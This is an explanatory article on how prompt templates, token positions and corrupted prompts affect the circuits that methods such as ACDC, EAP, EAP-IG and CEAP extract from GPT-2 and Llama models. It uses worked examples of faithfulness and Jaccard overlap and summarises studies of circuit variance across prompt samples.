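# How prompt templates, token positions and corrupted inputs change the circuits found in language models

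## What is an extracted circuit, and which choices produce it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components of a neural network compute its outputs. Much of this work on language models, which predict the next piece of a text, has involved searching for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that largely reproduces the model's behaviour on one task when the experimenter ablates the rest, replacing their internal values with others, such as zeros or averages. If a few dozen components can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" nearly as well as the whole model does, an explanation of the behaviour can start with those components.

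Researchers extract a circuit by running a model on prompts they have chosen, comparing those runs with runs on altered prompts, and keeping the connections that made a difference. The model's weights don't label these connections as a circuit, and whether other prompts would lead to the same ones has to be tested. Understanding the results of such tests requires knowing the extraction procedure in some detail.

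### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which two kinds of component update. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from an earlier name to the last word of the prompt. An MLP block, a small conventional neural network, works on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output to it instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based the method of analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this addition. They point out that the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and that the heads within a layer contribute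 to that sum independently.

The sum determines the graph, whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, with the token vectors at one end and the model's output scores at the other. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so every earlier node has an edge to every later one, even with ten layers in between. An edge represents the earlier node's output as one term in the later node's input. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, edges are useful because replacing a node's whole output changes the input to every later component, while replacing a single edge changes it for only one.

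Most of the well-known circuits come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, count 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges. Each earlier node has three edges into each head, one each for the head's query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies from there. Of the total, 31,320 edges go into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

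A head acts at every token position of the prompt, so researchers must also choose whether to count it in the graph as a single node or as one node per position. The edge count above is based on one node per head.

### Tasks, corrupted prompts and metrics

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier studies had followed by hand. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that shows it and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model into parts, then intervene on those parts repeatedly to remove the unnecessary ones. In practice, according to the paper, researchers repeat these steps several times with a slightly different dataset or granularity until the explanation satisfies them, so the choice of prompts is part of the search.

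Each clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, needs a corrupted prompt that keeps most of its wording but removes or reverses whatever produces the answer. Three tasks recur in this literature. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must name the person who receives something. In Greater-Than, it must complete a span of years with a plausible end year. In subject-verb agreement, it must continue with a singular or plural verb. The versions below, with GPT-2 small's average results, follow Hanna and colleagues.

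| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Metric | Clean result | Corrupted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Probability of 42 to 99 minus probability of 00 to 41 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
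| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | Probability of plural verbs minus probability of singular verbs | 0.16 | −0.16 |

A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit difference suits tasks with one right and one wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues prefer to add up probabilities when many answers are acceptable, as with years, because sums of logits are not meaningful. They avoid the probability difference for single answers because earlier work reported that it can hide components that work against the right answer.

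The last two columns show two kinds of corruption. In IOI, the corrupted prompt makes the model about equally likely to answer "Mary" or "John", so the metric falls to about zero. In subject-verb agreement, the corrupted prompt makes the opposite answer correct, and the metric changes sign.

Most prompts come from templates, which are sentence frames with slots. The original Greater-Than study uses one template, in which a noun "lasted from the year" given in the prompt to a second year whose last two digits the model must supply. The 120 nouns include "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". The study excludes years that GPT-2 stores as a single token, such as 1700, because they never appear split into two tokens in ordinary text. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues drew 2,000 sentences of varied structure from an existing dataset. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a recent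 benchmark, includes an arithmetic task with six templates for every pair of numbers, to isolate behaviour that does not depend on one wording.

### Scoring the edges

Activation patching is the basic experiment. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every activation, meaning the values the components produce. Then comes a run on the clean prompt in which one edge carries its stored corrupted value, while everything downstream recomputes as usual. The change in the output is the edge score. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

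edge score = | L(clean run with the edge at its corrupted value) − L(clean run) |

where L is the metric or a loss. Consider IOI. An edge that carries the information that "John" has occurred twice should score high, because nobody occurs twice in the Sally prompt. An edge that carries only the fact that the scene is a store should score close to zero, since both prompts mention the store and the swap replaces like with like. Patching measures the effect of what differs between the two prompts and nothing else.

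It is also slow, because every edge needs its own run for each pair of prompts. A thousand pairs on GPT-2 small would take more than 32 million runs.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces each edge's value with the corrupted one. It then measures how much further the output distribution moves from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge and tests the next one on the remaining graph. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The threshold determines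 the size of the circuit, and there is no theory for choosing it.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, gives up exactness for speed. Instead of making each substitution it estimates the result from a slope. Take an edge from node u to node v. Let z be the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and g the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input of v changes, measured on the clean prompt. Then

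edge score ≈ (z′ − z) · g

If the edge carried a single number that went from 2 on the clean prompt to 5 on the corrupted prompt, and the loss rose by 0.1 per unit, the score would be 0.3. Scoring all edges together takes one run on the corrupted prompt, plus one forward and one backward run on the clean prompt. The score is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it can be inaccurate if the slope changes between the clean and corrupted values.

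EAP's estimates often don't match true patching scores closely. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a code documentation task in a small model and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of their three tasks. Getting the important edges roughly right seems to have been enough on those two.

The worst case is a loss that is flat at the clean prompt and steep a little further on. EAP then gives a score near zero to an edge that matters a great deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the influence of inputs. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in m steps from corrupted to clean, takes the gradient at each step, and averages:

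edge score ≈ (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

With m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which is about five times slower than EAP but still takes far less compute than patching. The gain was largest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low. The averaging helped less on IOI. With the logit difference as metric, circuits from both approximations levelled off at about 0.6 on the faithfulness scale explained below, while circuits from true patching quickly passed 0.8.

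EAP-IG has nonetheless become the default. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) call it the current state of the art in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the three teams in a public circuit discovery competition built on EAP-IG's scores, one by averaging them with those of other methods and the other by selecting edges more carefully afterwards.

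### From scores to a circuit, and how to judge it

Each of these formulas scores one edge on one pair of prompts, and the gradient methods first give a separate score for every token position. A circuit needs a single score per edge, so the scores are usually summed over positions and averaged over prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes averaging over examples as common to the whole family of methods. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic methods commonly aggregate over positions too, which can let scores of opposite sign cancel. Aggregating over positions produces a position-aggregated circuit, which includes an edge at all positions or at none.

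Once the edges are scored, the simplest way to choose a circuit is to keep the few hundred edges with the highest absolute scores. Absolute scores are used because some edges push against the right answer and are still part of how the model behaves. This method can leave fragments, such as a head that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit, so Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, and they then delete any dead ends. They aim for 1 to 2% of the model's edges. Rai and colleagues describe a common stopping rule, which is to take the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on prompts held back from the search.

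Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. To measure it, the researcher runs the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. (Other replacement values are possible, and the choice among them is a subject of its own.) Writing m for the metric, the standard formula is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(fully ablated model)) / (m(full model) − m(fully ablated model))

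On IOI, the full model scores 3.80, and the fully ablated model, which is equivalent to running the model on the corrupted prompt, scores 0.03. If a circuit of 400 edges scored 3.05, its faithfulness would be (3.05 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 3.02 / 3.77, or about 0.80. Faithfulness can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. As Rai and colleagues point out, a circuit without the edges that suppress the answer can outperform the full model, which puts its faithfulness above 1, and a circuit that does worse than the ablated model has a faithfulness below 0.

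Because the faithfulness score depends on how many edges a circuit keeps, Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits of many sizes instead of rating single circuits. Their benchmark starts at a thousandth of the model's edges and measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

Many different circuits can reach the same faithfulness, so comparing two of them takes another measure. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges they share by the number found in either:

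J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits of 400 edges share 300, they have 500 distinct edges between them and a Jaccard index of 300 / 500 = 0.6. The index is only 0.6 even though each circuit contains three quarters of the other's edges. Two random sets of 400 edges from GPT-2 small would share about five, for an index of roughly 0.006. The index also weights every edge equally, although some edges, such as the one into the first MLP block, can determine whether a circuit works.

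### The hand-built IOI circuit

Most of these decisions predate the algorithms. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) worked out the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small by hand, and researchers have used that circuit as a reference for later methods.

They wrote 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to A", and used each with the two names in either order. Names came from a list of 100, and places and objects from lists of 20. All were single tokens, so that positions would line up. The templates are similar, since nearly all open with two people together at some place, and in most of them one then gives the other something.

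Wang and colleagues built position into their analysis by defining each node as a pair of a head and a token position. They named the tokens that matter: IO for the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 and S2 for the first and second mention of the subject ("John"), S1+1 for the token after S1, and END for the last token of the prompt. The finished circuit has 26 heads and includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. In outline, some heads active at S2 look back to S1 and signal that a name has come up twice. Another group, at END, passes this signal on, which steers attention away from the repeated name. The "name mover" heads, also at END, then copy the remaining name. The circuit also contains heads that push the output away from the correct answer, and backup heads that take over the copying when someone ablates the name movers.

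For corrupted prompts, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" (an example from Miller and colleagues). To ablate a node, they replaced its activation with its average over such prompts. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so they argue that averaging over those prompts would preserve the information they wanted to delete. They averaged separately for each template, since the tenth token may be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

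They found the heads using path patching, a relative of edge patching that replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to chosen later components, and traced the computation backwards from the logits. They left the MLP blocks out of the search and kept them running throughout. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, reaching 87% of the full model's value. This percentage does not subtract an ablated baseline, so it is not quite comparable with the ratio above.

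### Where the three choices enter

In the automatic pipeline, template, position and corrupted prompt all meet in the number that decides an edge's fate. For EAP, with N pairs of prompts indexed by i and token positions indexed by t, that number is

S(edge) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ (z′ᵢₜ − zᵢₜ) · gᵢₜ

The templates determine which prompts the outer sum runs over. When fifteen templates appear in equal proportion, each has a fifteenth of the weight it would have if used alone. An edge that matters in only one template can therefore drop out of the ranking just because the other templates are included.

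The inner sum runs over token positions. Skipping that sum and ranking the terms separately at each position t gives a position-aware circuit, in which an edge can be present at S2 and absent at END. This requires position t to have the same role in every prompt, which depends on the choice of template. The single Greater-Than template guarantees this for every position, while the 15 IOI templates guarantee it only for the few tokens that Wang and colleagues named.

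The corrupted prompt supplies z′ for the score. In the faithfulness test, it also provides the values for all the edges outside the circuit and sets the zero point of the scale. It often affects the metric too, because the wrong answer in a logit difference may be the right answer for the corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Their benchmark pairs every clean prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt, so that two discovery methods cannot produce different results merely because their users corrupted the prompts differently.

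## How much does the circuit change when only the sample of prompts changes?

Two researchers who use the same model, templates and scoring method can extract different circuits just because they filled the templates with different names. The size of that difference is the baseline for every other comparison. If two random samples of IOI prompts give circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.6, an index of 0.6 between the circuits for two templates is no evidence that the model handles the templates differently.

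### A circuit as a statistical estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) treat an edge's score as an estimate from a sample. Researchers want the edge's mean score over every prompt the task allows, but they have only a sample of those prompts, so they apply the cut-off for including edges to the sample mean. The resulting circuit therefore has a sampling error, which circuit papers often don't report.

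They first measured how much each edge's score varied between prompt pairs in GPT-2 small. When they patched edges exactly, one pair at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. For the faster EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean. On IOI, EAP's scores had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were reduced even more.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's signal is often weaker than the noise. This is true of a single prompt pair, but averaging over N independent pairs divides the noise by √N. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the standard error after 100 pairs is 10% of the mean. An error of that size won't remove an edge that scores far above the cut-off, but it can change the ranking of edges with nearly equal scores.

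### Near-ties at the cut-off

Suppose a model has five edges and the circuit keeps the top three. Two samples of prompts give these mean scores:

| Edge | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The circuit has changed from A, B, C to A, B, D, although no score has changed by more than 0.02. The two circuits share two of their four distinct edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.5. In the first sample, the shared edges account for 88% of the circuit's total score.

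If the first column gives the true means, and each score varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean, as the exact effects did, D would overtake C in about a quarter of samples of 100 prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, as with EAP, the proportion rises to more than a third. With 1,000 prompts and the smaller variation, it falls to one or two samples in a hundred. More data therefore settles any particular near-tie, although a graph with tens of thousands of edges is likely to contain closer ones. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports the expected trend in vision transformers, which apply the same architecture to images. The study extracted 20 circuits per image class at each of five sample sizes, from 8 to 128, and the overlap between circuits from samples of the same size rose steadily as the samples grew.

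If near-ties cause most of the instability, the edges that appear in some circuits but not others should be weak. *CIRCUS* (2026) offers some support, though it varied the pruning settings and not the prompts. Edges kept under all 25 settings had, on average, about 70 times as much influence as edges kept under only one. But this influence is a calculated attribution. The rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29, so an unstable edge can still be important.

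### Resampled and fresh datasets

Méloux and colleagues measured how unstable whole circuits are in GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and the Instruct version of the Llama model, which was trained further to follow instructions. They studied IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, and used EAP-IG as the scoring method. They made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original and putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They extracted a circuit from each resample and compared the circuits in pairs. In a separate test, they repeated the extraction on newly generated datasets for the same task.

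They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, fresh data | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
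| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| **Average** | | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.440** | **0.300** |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.790 means about 88%. (Paraphrased prompts, which Méloux and colleagues tried on five of the eight pairs of model and task, gave 0.799.)

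The bootstrap figure is lower, which is odd. In theory, bootstrap resamples should agree with each other about as much as fresh datasets of the same size do, because the spread between resamples is meant to imitate the spread between fresh samples. One might even expect resamples to agree more, because fresh datasets share prompts only by coincidence, while each resample of a large dataset contains about 63% of the original prompts and any two have about 40% of the originals in common.

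Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise disturbs individual edges, while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompt distribution. This can't explain the gap alone, because fresh datasets also contain sampling noise. The mix of tasks can't explain it either, since both averages cover the same eight pairs.

If the resamples and the fresh datasets came from the same population of prompts, their circuits should fail about equally often. But on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 0.66 with the resamples and 0.15 with fresh data. The paper names two sources of IOI prompts, a dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a generator from Wang and colleagues. If the resamples came from the dataset and the fresh prompts from the generator, the comparison also reflects a change in the source of the prompts. On the other two tasks, the errors nearly match, and the gap between the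 averages is smaller but still present, at 0.525 and 0.705 when GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement is also excluded. The remaining gap could arise if the bootstrap used a smaller source dataset, since smaller samples give noisier means.

### Very small circuits

The perfect score is an artefact of the circuit's small size. Méloux and colleagues started from the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path ran from the input to the output. In their comparison of different settings, standard EAP-IG found a subject-verb agreement circuit with a single edge in GPT-2 small, so an index of 1.00 means only that the same edge came first every time. The circuits in the two Llama models had seven edges each on IOI and between 16 and 26 on the other tasks. The IOI errors in that comparison almost equal the bootstrap errors, which suggests that the bootstrapped circuits were about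 as small.

In a circuit of seven edges, swapping even one edge lowers the index considerably. Two such circuits that share four edges have an index of 4/10, close to the 0.39 and 0.34 in the table. These circuits also disagreed with the full model on two thirds of the prompts, so they were poor explanations of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, which is 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small. We may not be able to infer much about circuits of that size from the average of 0.561.

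Some pairs of circuits were also much more alike than others. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the index had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, which Méloux and colleagues interpret as distinct circuits that satisfy the scoring criteria equally well. The requirement for a connected path could also produce clusters, because one edge near the cut-off can complete or break a path, and the search then keeps or discards everything that depends on it.

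In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026), fresh samples of prompts alone changed the circuits much less than changes in data, settings and experimental set-up together. The paper's plain-language summary states that two researchers studying the same model and task could easily reach completely different conclusions, but this refers to the combined changes.

### Other measurements of the baseline

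Later studies have found a similar range with other methods. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two random draws of contrasting examples for Google's Gemma-2-2B gave circuits with an index of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.58 on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The study used these circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors from the two draws pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (the maximum is 1). Each vector averages over many parts of the circuit, so a few different edges barely change it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), between 27% and 79% of edges appeared in only one or two of three extractions under a single condition.

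A low index can also mean that two circuits differ in size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, reports a median index of 0.53 between random seeds on IOI, yet 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. These figures are consistent with one circuit lying almost entirely inside another about 1.7 times its size. Such circuits share the important edges and differ mainly in how many less important ones they include.

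A high index can also mislead, because almost any two selections overlap when there are few candidates to choose from. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), repeated extractions gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. The IOI circuits in *Circuit Condensation* had a lower index but overlapped 205 times as much as expected by chance. An index is hard to interpret without both the chance level and the overlap between repeated samples.

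### Reducing the variance with conductance

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring formula, and a better formula can remove it. Wu and colleagues propose a method called CEAP, or conductance-based EAP, which needs about as much computation as EAP-IG. It keeps EAP-IG's m-step blend of the two prompts' token vectors but weights the gradients differently. Write z₀, z₁, … zₘ for the edge's activation along the way, and g₀, g₁, … for the gradient at the start of each step. Then

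EAP-IG score = (zₘ − z₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁) / m

CEAP score = (z₁ − z₀) · g₀ + (z₂ − z₁) · g₁ + … + (zₘ − zₘ₋₁) · gₘ₋₁

With infinitely many steps, and α for the fraction of the way travelled, these become

EAP-IG score = [z(1) − z(0)] · ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

CEAP score = ∫₀¹ g(α) · (dz/dα) dα

The second quantity is the conductance. (Both scores run from corrupted to clean, which reverses the sign used earlier but not the absolute value that decides the ranking.)

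EAP-IG averages the gradients equally, which would be exact if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. The token vectors do change evenly, but an activation deep inside the model may barely change for half of the blend and then jump. CEAP instead multiplies the activation's change at each step by the gradient at that step.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. Suppose the output is a sum of separate branches. If patching branch A changes the output more than patching branch B, then A must receive the larger absolute score. EAP-IG can violate this, as their counterexample shows (all quantities tripled here to avoid fractions):

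| Part of the blend | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Last third | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

Branch A moves most in the middle third, where the output does not respond to it. Its true effect is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while B's is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. EAP-IG gives A a score of 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3, and B a score of 9 × 1/3 = 3, so it ranks A first. CEAP gives 2 and 3, which match the true effects. If the circuit had room for only one of the two edges, EAP-IG would keep A even though B has the larger effect.

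The proof covers only outputs that are sums of branches. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers transform it nonlinearly, and the proof does not extend to them. Wu and colleagues argue that the sum is still informative as a first approximation. The theorem also concerns whether a formula ranks edges correctly, not whether it ranks them consistently across samples, since it could make the same mistake on every sample. Whether CEAP lowers the variance therefore has to be tested by experiment.

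For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of roughly 10,000, extracted a circuit from each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They treated each template separately and repeated the comparison at many circuit sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more. Both methods used 200 steps to approximate the integral, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues used, so a coarse approximation is unlikely to explain the difference.

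However, they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges along a path on which the whole model responds to the blended input. The faithfulness test fixes the excluded edges at their corrupted values, which takes the activations off that path and may introduce errors larger than CEAP's advantage. No scoring formula can remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects, because the edge matters more on some prompts than others.

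### Extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts

The faithfulness of a fixed circuit can vary widely from one prompt to the next. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the absolute difference between the faithfulness score and 1. For one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. Unfaithfulness rose to around 80 as they added edges, although a larger circuit should come closer to the full model. They had extracted these circuits from that prompt alone, so averaging over dissimilar prompts can't explain the increase.

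The cause is mostly division by a small number. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, meaning the change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Consider two invented prompts:

| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Faithfulness | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 21 | 20 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

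The raw gap between the circuit and the full model is the same on both prompts, but unfaithfulness is 50 times as high on the first, where the corruption barely changes the full model's output. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, extreme unfaithfulness also tended to occur on prompts where the corruption had a near-zero effect, although the raw gap was generally smaller on those prompts. Both patterns held across most templates of the three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Greater-Than was a partial exception, where the gap first grew with the effect and then shrank.

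Division is not quite the whole explanation, because when the effect is larger, the highest-scoring edges account for most of the increase, while the many weak edges change little. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling. On a prompt with a small effect, the scores are therefore spread more evenly, and a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total score. The circuit omits relatively more of the computation on such prompts, but they also show little of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

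This affects how researchers should summarise faithfulness over a dataset. Averaging the unfaithfulness of the two invented prompts gives 10.2, almost all of it from the prompt on which the model's effect is only 0.01. Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the effects first and divide once, as the standard formula does when its metric is an average over prompts. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.21 + 0.30) / (0.01 + 0.50) = 1, a perfect score, because its overshoot of 0.20 on one prompt cancels its shortfall of 0.20 on the other.

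## What does the choice of corrupted prompt reveal or hide?

Drawing new prompts adds noise to an edge's score, but corrupting the same prompts in a different way changes what the score measures. Two ways of corrupting prompts can therefore produce different circuits, no matter how many prompts the researcher uses.

### Why shared computation scores zero

EAP scores an edge as (z′ − z) · g, so an edge whose activation is the same on both prompts scores zero whatever the gradient. Suppose an edge carries the value 4 on both prompts and the metric rises by 0.5 per unit. The score is (4 − 4) × 0.5 = 0, although setting the edge to zero would lower the metric by about 2. Exact patching also finds no effect, because it replaces the 4 with another 4, and EAP-IG gives zero because it multiplies by the same difference. CEAP adds up changes along the blend of the two prompts, so it can give a nonzero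 score to an activation that changes midway and then returns, even though patching the edge would have no effect.

A circuit found by comparing two prompts explains why the model behaves differently on them. It leaves out whatever the model computes the same way on both, even if the model could not do the task without it. In Greater-Than, both prompts call for two digits after "to the year 17". A component that makes the model produce digits there rather than a word can have the same output on both prompts, so the circuit needs only the components that distinguish late years from early ones.

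The faithfulness test does not reveal when a circuit omits a shared component, meaning one with the same value on the clean and corrupted prompts. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one leaves the component working as usual outside the circuit, so the circuit can reach a faithfulness of 1 without it.

Some of these zeros are exact and easy to locate. In GPT-2 and similar models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The Sally corruption of the IOI sentence changes only the ninth word, the second "John", so every activation at the first eight words stays the same. The name movers copy "Mary" from the second word, but the edges that bring "Mary" to them at that position score zero. The name movers' own outputs still get nonzero scores, because the repeated "John" affects where they attend. All edges at the word after the first "John" also score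 zero, although Wang and colleagues listed it among the tokens that matter. A corruption that changed the first two names would make edges at both positions detectable.

### Three corruptions of one IOI sentence

A model can use at least three signals to complete the sentence: that a name occurs twice, which name it is, and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. The table shows how three corruptions affect these signals. Its entries follow from the wording of the prompts, not from experiments on each corruption.

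| | Three unrelated names | New names, same pattern | Repeated name swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to | When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to |
| Unchanged | Sentence frame | Sentence frame, repetition, position of the repeated name | Sentence frame, opening clause, repetition |
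| Detectable signals | Repetition, position, name identity | Name identity | Position, name identity |
| Right answer | None | Anna | John |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | About 0 | About 0 | About −3.8 |

Using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt removes the repetition, along with the repeated name's identity and position. All three signals can then contribute to the scores, but a high score doesn't indicate which signal an edge carries. Haklay and colleagues use this corruption and keep "Mary" minus "John" as the metric. Neither name occurs in the corrupted prompt, so the metric should be close to zero there.

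If the corrupted prompt replaces the names but keeps their pattern, one name still appears twice, in the same positions. A head that signals only that a name has occurred twice therefore has the same output on the original and corrupted prompts and scores zero, while edges that carry the names themselves can have nonzero scores. A head may also combine several signals in one output vector, and its score then reflects only the part that changes between the prompts.

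This corruption also requires choosing which wrong answer to use in the metric. "Mary" minus "John" still tests whether the model favors the recipient over the giver. Mueller and colleagues instead subtract the right answer to the corrupted prompt from the right answer to the original, which here would give "Mary" minus "Anna". A circuit that raised "Mary" and "John" equally would score well on that metric even if it did not distinguish the recipient from the giver. In a similar example of theirs, the corruption replaces a name with a random one. The task is then to choose the indirect object over a random name, which is different from producing the indirect object.

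Swapping the repeated name keeps both candidate names in the prompt but makes the other one the correct answer. Both prompts contain a repetition, so a signal that only marks repetition scores zero. The repeated name changes from "John", the second name in the prompt, to "Mary", the first, so the scores don't distinguish the effect of the name from the effect of its position.

The swap also moves the zero point of the faithfulness scale. If GPT-2 small does as well on the swapped sentences as on the originals, the fully ablated model scores about −3.8, compared with about 0 when no name repeats. A faithfulness of 0.5 then means that the circuit scores "Mary" and "John" equally, whereas with the Sally prompt it means that the circuit still scores "Mary" about 1.9 higher. The assumption of equal performance is reasonable, since Mueller and colleagues found the same accuracy on the original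 IOI prompts and on every corrupted version that has a right answer.

### Measuring the name and position signals

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues supplies eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt, some of which separate the repeated name's identity from its position. They used these to repeat an experiment by Wang and colleagues on four heads in GPT-2 small that steer attention away from the repeated name. They ran the model on a clean prompt, replaced the outputs of the four heads with those from a corrupted prompt, and fitted a linear formula to the resulting logit differences:

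logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

Each signal is 1 if the corruption leaves it unchanged and −1 if the corruption reverses it. For the sentence about Mary and John, the formula gives these predictions:

| Prompt that supplies the four heads' outputs | What changes | Predicted "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Nothing | 2.82 |
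| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Name | 1.29 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Position | −1.19 |
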